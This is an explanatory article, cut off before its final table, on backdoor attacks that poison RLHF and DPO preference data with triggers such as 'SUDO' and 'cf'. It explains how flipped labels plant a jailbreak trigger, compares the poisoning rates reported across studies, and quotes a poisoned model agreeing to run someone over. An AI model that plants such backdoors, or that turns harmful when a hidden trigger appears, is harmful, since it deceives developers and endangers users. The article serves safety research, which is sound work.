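# Backdoor attacks on RLHF with rare-token and static triggers: results and limitations

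## How preference training works and how a trigger can corrupt it

A large language model first learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. A model trained only this way is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human judgments. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though researchers who study attacks on it use the name loosely for any fine-tuning on human preferences, including methods without reinforcement learning. Developers use RLHF partly to make chatbots refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a burglary.

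The judgments come from many people, often contractors, and a developer cannot easily check every one. Someone who corrupts a small share of the judgments can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular signal, called the *trigger*. Since 2023 researchers have planted backdoors in test models using triggers as simple as the letters "cf" or the word "SUDO".

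### From example answers to PPO

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the pipeline that most of the backdoor studies use in some form. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The resulting SFT model writes like an assistant but is still unreliable.

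The next step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI showed its labelers between four and nine answers to a prompt, asked them to rank the answers, and split each ranking into pairs. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, so labels that most other labelers would dispute are common in this kind of data.

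The pairs then serve to train a *reward model*. This is a second network, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that puts out a single number, the reward, instead of text. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to human choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form:

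$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which we call the reward margin. If the margin is 0, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If a safe answer scores 1 point more than a harmful one, the chance that a person prefers the safe answer is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. If the margin is −1, the chance is 27%.

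To fit the reward model, developers minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The letter $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ for the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ for the chosen answer ("win") and $y_l$ for the rejected one ("lose"). $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the pairs, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so training raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected answers.

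Finally the chat model itself goes through reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The chat model writes its own answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

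where $x \sim D$ now means a prompt from the training stock, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chat model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities lie apart and equals zero when they match. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without this penalty the chat model can wander into text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto a few answers that happen to score well.

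### DPO, the route without a reward model

PPO is expensive and touchy. Rafailov and colleagues found that a developer can get rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the chat model that maximises the PPO objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

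The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is too expensive to estimate in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and now the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers in a pair, so it vanishes from the reward margin. What remains is built from one ratio, $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the chat model's probability for an answer divided by the SFT model's. Putting it into the reward-model loss yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

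$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The other symbols keep their meanings. An answer's reward now measures how much more likely the answer is under the chat model than under the SFT model. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and steadier to train.

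### Anatomy of a poisoned pair

Suppose a safety dataset contains a prompt asking how to break into a neighbour's house, with one answer that refuses and one that helps. An honest annotator marks the refusal as chosen. An attacker poisons the pair by adding the trigger to the prompt and flipping the label, without changing the text of either answer. The answer that helps is now marked as chosen.

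Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, the study that made "SUDO" the standard example, express the intended effect on the reward model as two inequalities. With $t$ for the trigger, and the answers renamed for clarity, they amount to

$$r_\phi(x, y_{\text{safe}}) > r_\phi(x, y_{\text{harmful}}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_\phi(x+t,\, y_{\text{safe}}) < r_\phi(x+t,\, y_{\text{harmful}})$$

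In the earlier example, adding the trigger to the prompt changes the margin in favour of the safe answer from +1 to −1. This lowers the predicted chance that a person prefers the safe answer from 73% to 27%, even though people's actual preferences haven't changed.

The two inequalities are compatible. If the trigger never occurs in the honest pairs, a reward model can fit every honest label and every poisoned label, which gives the lowest loss. Reversing the margin on a poisoned pair cuts the loss on that pair from 1.31 to 0.31 and need not raise the loss on any other pair.

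An attacker wants the finished chat model to misbehave when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent, so that a developer who tests it with ordinary prompts finds nothing wrong. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states these aims as an optimisation problem. The attacker tries to make harmful answers to the targeted prompts as likely as possible, while keeping harmful answers to normal prompts below a small limit and the number of poisoned pairs below a fixed share of the dataset.

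That share is the *poisoning rate*. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a safety dataset of 42,537 pairs from the AI company Anthropic, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% would be only roughly 212 pairs.

The intended misbehaviour varies between attacks. Rando and Tramèr wanted a *universal* backdoor that works on any harmful request, including requests on topics absent from the poisoned pairs. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) wanted only longer answers, reasoning that commercial services charge by the token.

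A poisoned pair does not stand out by its subject, because safety data deliberately includes many harmful prompts to teach the model what to refuse. A single odd label is also weak evidence of poisoning, because honest labelers often disagree. The trigger, however, may make the pair detectable.

Poisoned preference data affects the chat model differently under PPO and DPO. Under PPO, the attacker's labels are used to train only the reward model. The chat model then generates its own answers, and it must produce a harmful one before the corrupted reward can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, triggers included, during PPO, as Anthropic's published procedure suggests. For InstructGPT, however, OpenAI compiled a separate dataset of PPO prompts, drawn only from customers' requests. Without the reuse, the trigger might never appear during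 PPO. Under DPO, the harmful answer is already in the preference pair, and each training step directly raises its probability. DPO therefore looks easier to poison in theory, but the formulas cannot show how much easier.

One variant places the trigger in front of an answer. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled answers with the trigger as preferred, and their reward models learned to favour answers containing it, whatever the prompt. This is a weakness in a reward model, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a user types a secret word into a chatbot.

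### Who the attacker is

The studies disagree a good deal about what an attacker can do, and their results depend on it.

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes a malicious supplier who has complete control over training, publishes the resulting model or reward model, and waits for someone to download it. Nobody inspects the training data, so a high poisoning rate has little downside for the attacker.

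Rando and Tramèr assume that the attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and ranks the model's answers, but cannot write the answers or interfere with the training. This assumption follows Anthropic's data collection, in which the same person wrote the prompts and ranked the answers for each pair. Rando and Tramèr say that giving these jobs to different people would make the process more robust. Dutta and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who can alter a small part of the prompts and flip the labels but cannot see the model's internals.

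Some attackers at this level know more than an annotator normally would. In part of their work on DPO, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues let the attacker use a model trained on the clean data to pick the most damaging pairs to poison.

Wang and colleagues argue that annotators can typically only rank responses, so an attack that inserts "cf" or "SUDO" into prompts assumes access that annotators lack. Their own attacker only flips labels and therefore has to use a trigger that already occurs in the prompts, for which they used questions that start with "How". But to choose which labels to flip, the attacker still needs to see the whole dataset and have a clean reward model to score it with. Whether any of these attacks could work at real companies depends on how those companies collect and check their data.

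### Types of trigger, and where rare tokens came from

A *static trigger* is the same string in every poisoned example. A *rare-token trigger* is a static trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, such as "cf" or "SUDO". A static trigger can also be a *fixed natural phrase* made of ordinary words. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) used "Now answer the question." at the start of the prompt, and Shen and colleagues used "That is a good question!" before the answer. "How" is also a static trigger, but it is a very common word. Other attacks vary the trigger between examples. *GREAT* uses thousands of different angry sentences, and *AdvBDGen* also rephrases each prompt differently.

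Rare-token triggers predate RLHF backdoors and come from work on text classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied an attacker who publishes a doctored model for others to fine-tune on their own data. Their triggers were "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each occurring fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books. Inserting "cf" into one scathing film review raised a classifier's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

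Kurita and colleagues chose rare words as triggers for two reasons. A common word such as "the" would activate the backdoor in unrelated texts and expose it. Because common words appear often in the victim's fine-tuning data, fine-tuning would also overwrite the association the attacker had built, whereas a word missing from that data keeps its altered meaning almost unchanged.

The second reason matters less for poisoned preference data, because the attacker's examples are part of the fine-tuning itself, so overwriting is a threat only if the developer continues training afterwards. The first reason still applies in full. A constant string is also easy to learn, because if it appears in every poisoned pair and nowhere else, it predicts the flipped label perfectly. *AdvBDGen* trained one model to mark prompts in a way that a second model could recognise, and without further constraints, the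 first model often inserted a constant string.

A pattern that is easy for a model to learn may also be easy for a developer to find. Wang and colleagues criticized the triggers "cf" and "SUDO" for this in 2023.

### Why the success rates do not line up

Most studies report an *attack success rate* (ASR), roughly the share of triggered test cases in which the attacker gets the desired result. That result differs so much between studies that the shared name is misleading.

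Checking whether a backdoor attack worked is easy for classifiers, since the output is one of a few labels. It is nearly as easy when the attack aims at a fixed sentence. If the backdoored model is supposed to reply "I don't know" to everything, a program can search the output for that string. Harmful answers vary too much to match against a string, and counting harmful keywords ignores the context.

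Researchers can also measure harm with a *clean reward score*. They train a reward model on unpoisoned data and use it to score the chat model's answers, treating low scores as a sign of harm. Rando and Tramèr delete the trigger from the prompt before scoring, so that any difference reflects the answer alone. The scores have no natural zero, however, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward would not change its predictions, so a score of −2 in one study cannot be compared with a score of −2 in another. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge in *AdvBDGen* that a reward model can also fail on unfamiliar text and that it does not directly measure whether an answer follows the prompt.

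The alternative is to use another language model as the judge. In both studies led by Pathmanathan, GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 5. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify each answer as harmful or not, and people who checked 200 of its verdicts agreed with 98.5% of them.

| Study | What the main number measures |
|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Share of texts outside the target category that the trigger moves into it |
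| Shi and colleagues | Success at switching the answer on a film-review sentiment task |
| Shen and colleagues | Share of poisoned test pairs on which the reward model gives the attacker's label |
| Rando and Tramèr | For reward models, accuracy on triggered pairs (low means success); for chat models, clean reward score |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, on DPO | Difference in clean reward score with and without the trigger; GPT-4 rating from 1 to 5 |
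| Pathmanathan and colleagues, *AdvBDGen* | Share of successful attacks according to a calibrated clean reward model |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of prompts on which the poisoned model writes more than the clean model |
| Dutta and colleagues | Share of answers that GPT-4.1 judges harmful |

The same trigger can have very different success rates on different tasks. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan and colleagues tested a constant trigger on classification and on the generation of harmful text. With 5% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 94% for classification and 63% for generation; with 1% poisoned, it was 68% and 50%. A success rate in the 90s for a sentiment classifier therefore does not indicate a stronger backdoor than one in the 60s for a chat model.

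The studies also have different baseline rates. In Wang and colleagues' study, a poisoned model whose average answer length had not changed could still write the longer answer on close to half the prompts by chance. Dutta and colleagues found that their poisoned models gave harmful answers to between 12% and 28% of normal prompts, depending on the model and the attack, so a 45% success rate there reflects a smaller effect of the trigger than it would in a model that never gave harmful answers to normal prompts. The safest comparison is between the same model's answers with and without the trigger, within a single study.

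## Experiments with rare words in reward models and PPO

An attacker who poisons preference data in a PPO pipeline can directly corrupt only the reward model, but users talk to the chat model that PPO trains with it, so the attack has to corrupt both. In the experiments with "SUDO", a few hundred poisoned conversations were enough to backdoor the reward model. Backdooring the chat model usually took more, and estimates of how many more differ between studies.

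### "cf" and the film reviews

Shi and colleagues describe BadGPT as the first backdoor attack on the reinforcement learning stage of a language model. They used GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to write the answers and DistilBERT, a compressed version of the text classifier BERT, as the reward model. Both were small and dated even in 2023. The data came from IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, rather than from human comparisons. GPT-2 classified each review's sentiment, and the reward model scored its answer.

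When 10% of the reward model's data was poisoned with the trigger "cf", the model had a clean accuracy of 92.47%, compared with 92.72% without poisoning, and an attack success rate of 97.23%. After reinforcement learning, GPT-2 had a clean accuracy of 92.64% and an attack success rate of 98.37%. For example, GPT-2 labelled a test review calling a film "absolutely idiotic" as negative, but switched to positive when the question contained "cf".

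The backdoor passed from the reward model to GPT-2 without any loss. This result is weak evidence about chat models, because GPT-2 had only two answers to choose from. It was bound to produce "positive" fairly often during training, which gave the corrupted reward model many chances to reinforce that answer. A chat model that has learned to refuse may hardly ever write a harmful answer, so the reward model would have few chances to reinforce one.

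The attacker in BadGPT also controls the entire training process, which an annotator does not. Shi and colleagues call their experiments initial and say they plan to test larger models.

Shen and colleagues tested reward models on more varied text: answers from the question site Stack Exchange, translations, summaries and paraphrased tweets. They poisoned 1% of the training data, with either "GOOD!" or a fixed sentence as the trigger. With "GOOD!", the attack succeeded on 86.2% of test pairs for a GPT-2 reward model with 0.1 billion parameters and on 85.5% for LLaMA-7B, which is about 70 times larger. With the fixed sentence, the rates were 89.7% and 88.4%. Average clean accuracy fell by at most about 2 percentage points.

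Shen and colleagues doubted that anyone could carry out this attack in practice, since most institutions select and guard their data carefully. Their paper is mainly about how ordinary inconsistencies in a reward model carry over to the chatbot trained with it. They trained chatbots to show this, but none with a backdoored reward model.

### "SUDO" in the reward model

Rando and Tramèr took that step in a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. Collecting new human judgments would have cost too much, so they simulated a malicious annotator by editing harmless-base, the part of Anthropic's preference data in which annotators tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the less harmful of two replies. In a random share of the conversations, Rando and Tramèr added "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels. Sudo is a Unix command that runs another command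 with administrator rights.

They started from the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. They first ran SFT on the chosen answers from harmless-base and a companion set about helpfulness, then trained reward models on harmless-base alone. For simplicity, they left the poisoned examples in the SFT data, although they state that the attack also works when the SFT data are clean.

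The test set had about 2,200 conversations, each scored once unchanged and once with the trigger "SUDO" added. Accuracy here means the share of conversations in which the safe answer gets the higher reward, so the attacker wants it to be low when the trigger is present.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned conversations (approx.) | 7B, clean | 7B, with "SUDO" | 13B, clean | 13B, with "SUDO" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
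| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The 7B reward model agrees with the human labels on only about 74% of clean conversations, so a trigger that reversed every ranking would lower accuracy to about 26%. At a 5% poisoning rate, accuracy with the trigger is 28.2%, so the reversal is nearly complete. Doubling the poisoning rate lowers accuracy by only one more point.

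At 0.5%, accuracy is 42.5%, roughly what we would expect if the trigger reversed two thirds of the rankings. So 212 poisoned conversations are enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer higher than the safe one more often than not.

The results on clean data would not make a developer suspect poisoning. The poisoned 7B reward models scored about a point higher on this data than the unpoisoned one.

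Accuracy does not measure the size of a reversal, so Rando and Tramèr also compared the reward margins with and without the trigger. At higher poisoning rates, the trigger made the reward model clearly favour the harmful answer in the pairs where it had most clearly favoured the safe one. This matters because PPO uses the size of the reward as well as the ranking.

Model size made no clear difference. With the trigger present, the two sizes are within 3 points of each other at every poisoning rate except 3%, where the larger model did worse. Each setting has a single figure with no error bar, so that gap may be due to chance.

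Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B reward models with six triggers other than "SUDO": a dollar sign, five question marks, "chuela2502", a jumble of digits and punctuation, "BeHarmfulNow" and "SuperGodModeActivated". All six worked about as well as "SUDO". Strings that describe the desired behaviour had no particular advantage over meaningless ones. Dollar signs and runs of question marks are not rare in ordinary text, so the reward model does not seem to need a rare trigger.

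Rando and Tramèr also tested two ways of selecting which conversations to poison, instead of choosing them at random. An "oracle" attacker used a clean reward model to find the pairs with the largest gap between the safe and the harmful answer. A single-topic attacker poisoned only prompts about one subject, such as murder. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, both attacks were weaker than random selection, because accuracy with the trigger stayed higher, at 49.1% for the oracle and 54.4% for the single topic, compared with 42.5% for random selection. At 3% both were stronger, with 29.0% and 30.2% compared with 38.2%, and at 5% all three were between 28% and 30%. Rando and Tramèr conclude that selection makes little difference.

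The single-topic result is still surprising. The test conversations included topics other than the poisoned one, so the reward model must have generalized the trigger to other kinds of harm.

### "SUDO" in the chat model

Rando and Tramèr ran PPO on the 7B and 13B SFT models to see whether the backdoor would reach the chat model. They used 7B reward models for both to save computation. They assumed that developers would reuse the reward model's prompts for PPO, so they did the same, including the prompts that contained triggers.

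They then generated answers to 224 test prompts, with and without "SUDO", and scored them with a clean reward model. They also did two control runs. In the first, PPO with a clean reward model made the answers much less harmful than SFT alone. In the second, adding "SUDO" to prompts for an unpoisoned model had no effect, which shows that the word is not a jailbreak by itself.

The universal backdoor appeared in both model sizes at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%, but did not appear below 5%. The attacker needed to poison about 2,100 conversations to backdoor the chat model, about ten times the 212 that had already damaged the reward model.

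The contrast is sharpest at 4% poisoning, where the 7B reward model's accuracy with the trigger was 30.4%, only 2 points above its value at 5%, yet the chat models stayed safe. One printed sample is a question about whether to run over a person blocking the car, with "SUDO" at the end. The 7B chat model with 4% poisoning answered "Please don't do this," and the 13B model with 5% poisoning answered yes.

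Rando and Tramèr judge whether a backdoor has emerged from plots of the distributions of clean reward scores. A trigger that worked on one prompt in ten might not stand out in these plots, so "at least 5%" is the poisoning rate at which the effect became obvious. The trigger may still have had some effect at 4%.

The average score on clean prompts held steady as the poisoning rate rose, which Rando and Tramèr take as a sign that the backdoor would be hard to detect. However, both models with 10% poisoning answered several untriggered prompts with only three dots. These answers do not lower the average because they are harmless, but anyone who read them would notice the problem. The pipeline was fragile even without poison, since both unpoisoned models answered the car question with "Sorry, what?" Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their models sometimes produce poor text and that they had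 to adjust the training settings to limit it.

#### The runs at 3% and the SFT comparison

The 5% figure applies to a setup with random poisoning, one epoch of PPO (one pass over the prompts), and a backdoor meant to work on every topic. Rando and Tramèr varied this setup at a poisoning rate of 3%, or about 1,276 conversations, and two of the changes made the attack succeed.

In one experiment, Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for two epochs with less than 5% of prompts poisoned. This exposed the chat model to triggered prompts about 2,550 times, compared with 2,127 times in a single epoch at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. They infer that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the absolute number.

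The other change was to poison only the most harmful conversations about murder. The trigger then worked well on prompts about murder but carried over poorly to other topics. By contrast, poisoning a single topic at 3% had reduced the reward model's accuracy to 30.2%. A reward model can therefore apply a trigger broadly while the chat model trained with it learns the trigger only for the poisoned topic.

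In a further run, Rando and Tramèr added the helpfulness data to both reward model training and PPO, because they suspected that training on harmlessness alone might teach the chat model to abstain from answering, which could hide a backdoor. Adding the data did not change how well the backdoor generalised.

To test whether PPO was needed, they also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with SFT only, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. The PPO attack succeeds at these rates, but SFT alone produced no universal backdoor. Earlier researchers had planted backdoors through SFT with only around 100 examples, but for narrower purposes, such as making a model speak badly of one named entity.

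The experiment supports the claim that imitating the chosen answers was not enough to make the backdoor generalise in this setup. This is weaker than Rando and Tramèr's conclusion that RLHF is what makes it generalise. SFT lacks both the reinforcement learning and the comparisons between better and worse answers used in their full pipeline, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Later work suggests that reinforcement learning is not required, because researchers have planted universal backdoors with DPO, which does not use it.

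#### One threshold, several citations

Later papers cite this result inconsistently. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, the preprint of the DPO study by Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), gives the requirement for PPO as "at least 4%" in the abstract, 3–4% in the introduction and 4–5% in the results. Dutta and colleagues include it in a general statement that 1–5% is enough for attacks of this kind. In a plain summary of their own work, Rando and Tramèr give at least 5% for the universal backdoor and about 3% for a narrow one. The 3% figure for "SUDO" needs qualification because it required a second epoch or a single topic.

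### Why the backdoor can get lost on the way

The attacker has no further control after the reward model is trained on the attacker's labels. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only one PPO prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and the chat model writes the response, which the attacker can neither choose nor label. The attack therefore depends on the corrupted reward model giving higher scores to harmful responses it was not trained on. If the chat model refuses every prompt containing "SUDO", there are no harmful responses to reward.

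A toy calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the chat model can only comply with a triggered prompt or refuse it. Let $q$ be its probability of complying, $z$ the log-odds of complying (the logarithm of $q/(1-q)$), and $\Delta$ the amount by which the corrupted reward model prefers compliance. If $J$ is the average reward on triggered prompts, then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q\,(1-q)\,\Delta$$

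This slope measures how strongly training pushes the model towards complying. If the model already complies half the time, the push is $0.25\,\Delta$. If it complies once in a hundred tries, the push is about $0.01\,\Delta$, or 25 times weaker. Only a share $p$ of the prompts contain the trigger, so the push over the whole training set is $p\,q\,(1-q)\,\Delta$.

Training on all the other prompts teaches the model to refuse. Until the model learns to treat triggered prompts differently, this training lowers $q$ for them too, which further weakens the push towards the backdoor. The model therefore has to learn the backdoor before it learns to refuse consistently. In practice, PPO limits its step size and penalises drift from the SFT model, so the formula cannot predict a specific threshold such as 5%. It does explain how a backdoor could fail at one rate and succeed at a slightly higher one.

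It also explains why BadGPT's attack did not weaken between the reward model and the policy. With two possible answers, $q$ starts somewhere in the middle of its range, where the push is strongest.

Rando and Tramèr give a similar explanation for the effect of the poisoning rate. More poison makes the reward model more confident, which raises $\Delta$. It also puts more triggered prompts into PPO, which raises $p$ and gives the chat model more chances to produce harmful answers. This explanation fits the results, but it has not been tested directly because they did not report how often their chat models wrote harmful answers during training.

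*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides some outside support for this. Its attacker uses no trigger and wants a model to mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. The experiments used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In this method, the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model then learns to imitate it. With poison equal to 1% to 5% of the data, the reward models ranked the wanted answers above the original good ones in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset and the sentiment. A single round of training doubled the frequency of wanted answers in most experiments.

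Everything that made "SUDO" difficult is easier here. The attack needs no trigger, so the model can produce a wanted answer on any prompt. With 32 attempts per prompt, even an unusual answer is likely to appear. The attacker also wrote the wanted answers and got them into the SFT data, so the model had already been trained on them. When Baumgärtner and colleagues kept the reward model's data separate from the language model's, the attack became less effective, as one would expect if the model has to produce the wanted answers before they can be rewarded.

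The "SUDO" result is harder to interpret, however, because Rando and Tramèr also left their poisoned examples in the SFT data. Their chat models had therefore been trained to give harmful answers after the trigger. If anything, this should have made the attack easier, yet it still needed a 5% poisoning rate.

Some of the gap may be unrelated to PPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a DPO experiment in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make any prompt related to AI elicit a negative opinion of AI. Two models learned to rank the attacker's answer above the alternative on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but their responses to new prompts only partly reflected this preference. Ranking is easier than generation because a model can consider one answer more likely than another and still be very unlikely to write either.

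Human annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to cope with many labels that look wrong. Rando and Tramèr suggest that this tolerance of noise also protects it against poisoned data. They did not test this hypothesis, because their experiments varied model size, the number of epochs, topic and the helpfulness data, but not the amount of label noise.

The paper's own results make the hypothesis hard to accept as it stands. The preference labels are used to train the reward model, so any tolerance for bad labels should have appeared there, but the reward model was compromised at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Random noise is also a poor model of this attack, because random labeling errors tend to cancel out, while the flipped labels all coincide with the same word.

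### "SUDO" at 1% on newer models

Dutta and colleagues got a very different figure for PPO. Their study, revised in 2026, compares "SUDO" with their own attack, which uses angry sentences. They trained two newer, smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with a reward model built from that same base model. With only 1% of the data poisoned, "SUDO" had an attack success rate of about 62% on both.

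The table shows the share of answers from the models poisoned with "SUDO" that GPT-4.1 judged harmful. These models' poisoned data did not include the angry sentences in the third column.

| Model and poisoning rate | Violent prompts with "SUDO" | Violent prompts with an angry sentence | "Normal" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 1% | 62.5% | 42.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2B, 10% | 70.1% | 46.3% | 23.8% |
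| Llama-3.2-3B, 1% | 62.3% | 43.7% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | 70.3% | 49.4% | 24.8% |

Several differences between this study and Rando and Tramèr's could explain why the latter saw no universal backdoor at 4%. The largest is probably the choice of prompts. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only prompts with violent intent and tested the attack only on such prompts. By their count, Harmless-base contains 8,578 of these. Poisoning 1% of the whole dataset affects about 425 conversations, and if all of them are violent, the trigger appears in about 5% of the violent prompts. At a rate of 10%, it appears in about half.

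So within the topic they tested, Dutta and colleagues' 1% poisoning rate is as dense as Rando and Tramèr's 5%. The closest comparison is the backdoor about murder, which worked at 3% and barely spread to other topics. Dutta and colleagues' figures don't show whether "SUDO" at 1% would make the model comply with requests on other topics, such as help with fraud.

Dutta and colleagues also trained differently, running three epochs of SFT before the preference stage and tuning their training settings on the "SUDO" attack itself. Both choices could favour the trigger. Their models might also be easier to poison, although size made no difference between 7B and 13B in the earlier study. Dutta and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown.

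The difference in measures may also explain the different results. Counting harmful answers with a judge can detect a backdoor that works only some of the time, whereas Rando and Tramèr looked for a visible shift in a distribution of scores. Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation, because GPT-4.1 agreed closely with a human check.

The most important figure is how often these models gave harmful answers without the trigger, and the published results don't settle it for violent prompts. The rates of 22% to 25% on normal prompts would put the effect of "SUDO" at about 40 points if used as the baseline, but most of those prompts weren't violent. The 200 normal prompts were 100 ordinary helpful requests, 50 helpful requests with a trigger added, and only 50 violent prompts without one. For Gemma-2B at 1%, 22.7% of 200 is about 45 harmful answers. If nearly all of them came from the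 50 violent prompts, as one might expect, the model answered about 90% of violent prompts harmfully with no trigger, more than it did with "SUDO". If they were spread evenly, the rate would be 22.7%. The published average is compatible with both, and Dutta and colleagues give no figures for an unpoisoned model.

The angry sentences are a better comparison because the prompts are violent in both cases and only the added text differs. "SUDO" raised the share of harmful answers by 19 to 24 percentage points over an angry sentence that the model had not seen in training. This baseline is also flawed, since an angry sentence may itself change how a model responds. Still, it suggests that at 1% poisoning the trigger had a real but moderate effect on models that already answered many violent prompts harmfully. Ten times as much poison raised the attack success rate by 8 points but increased its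 lead over the angry sentence by only 2 or 3.

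## Experiments with static triggers in DPO

When an attacker poisons preference pairs at random, a backdoor appears under DPO at roughly 4% to 5% of the data. This is similar to PPO, although one might expect DPO to need much less poison because the attacker's harmful answer is already in the preference pair. In the experiments, DPO needs much less only when the attacker has unusual access and can first train a model on the clean data, then use it to choose which pairs to poison. The often-quoted figure of 0.5% comes from this attack.

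### Random and selected pairs

Both figures come from the DPO study that Pathmanathan and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. They used the same harmless-base data as Rando and Tramèr and poisoned it in the same way, with a trigger at the end of the prompt. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B (from the French company Mistral AI) and Gemma 7B (from Google). Each model went through SFT and then two to five epochs of DPO. Both stages used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters.

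The attack aimed to create a universal backdoor, and the researchers tested it on 200 prompts. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. A 1 is a refusal, and a 2 is a harmless answer, such as a warning or general information. A 3 engages with the request without any precautions, a 4 contains prohibited content but not quite what the user wanted, and a 5 complies completely. The researchers also measured how much the clean reward score drops when the trigger is added to the prompt. A large drop means that the trigger makes the answers more harmful.

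These are the results for Llama 2 7B after five epochs:

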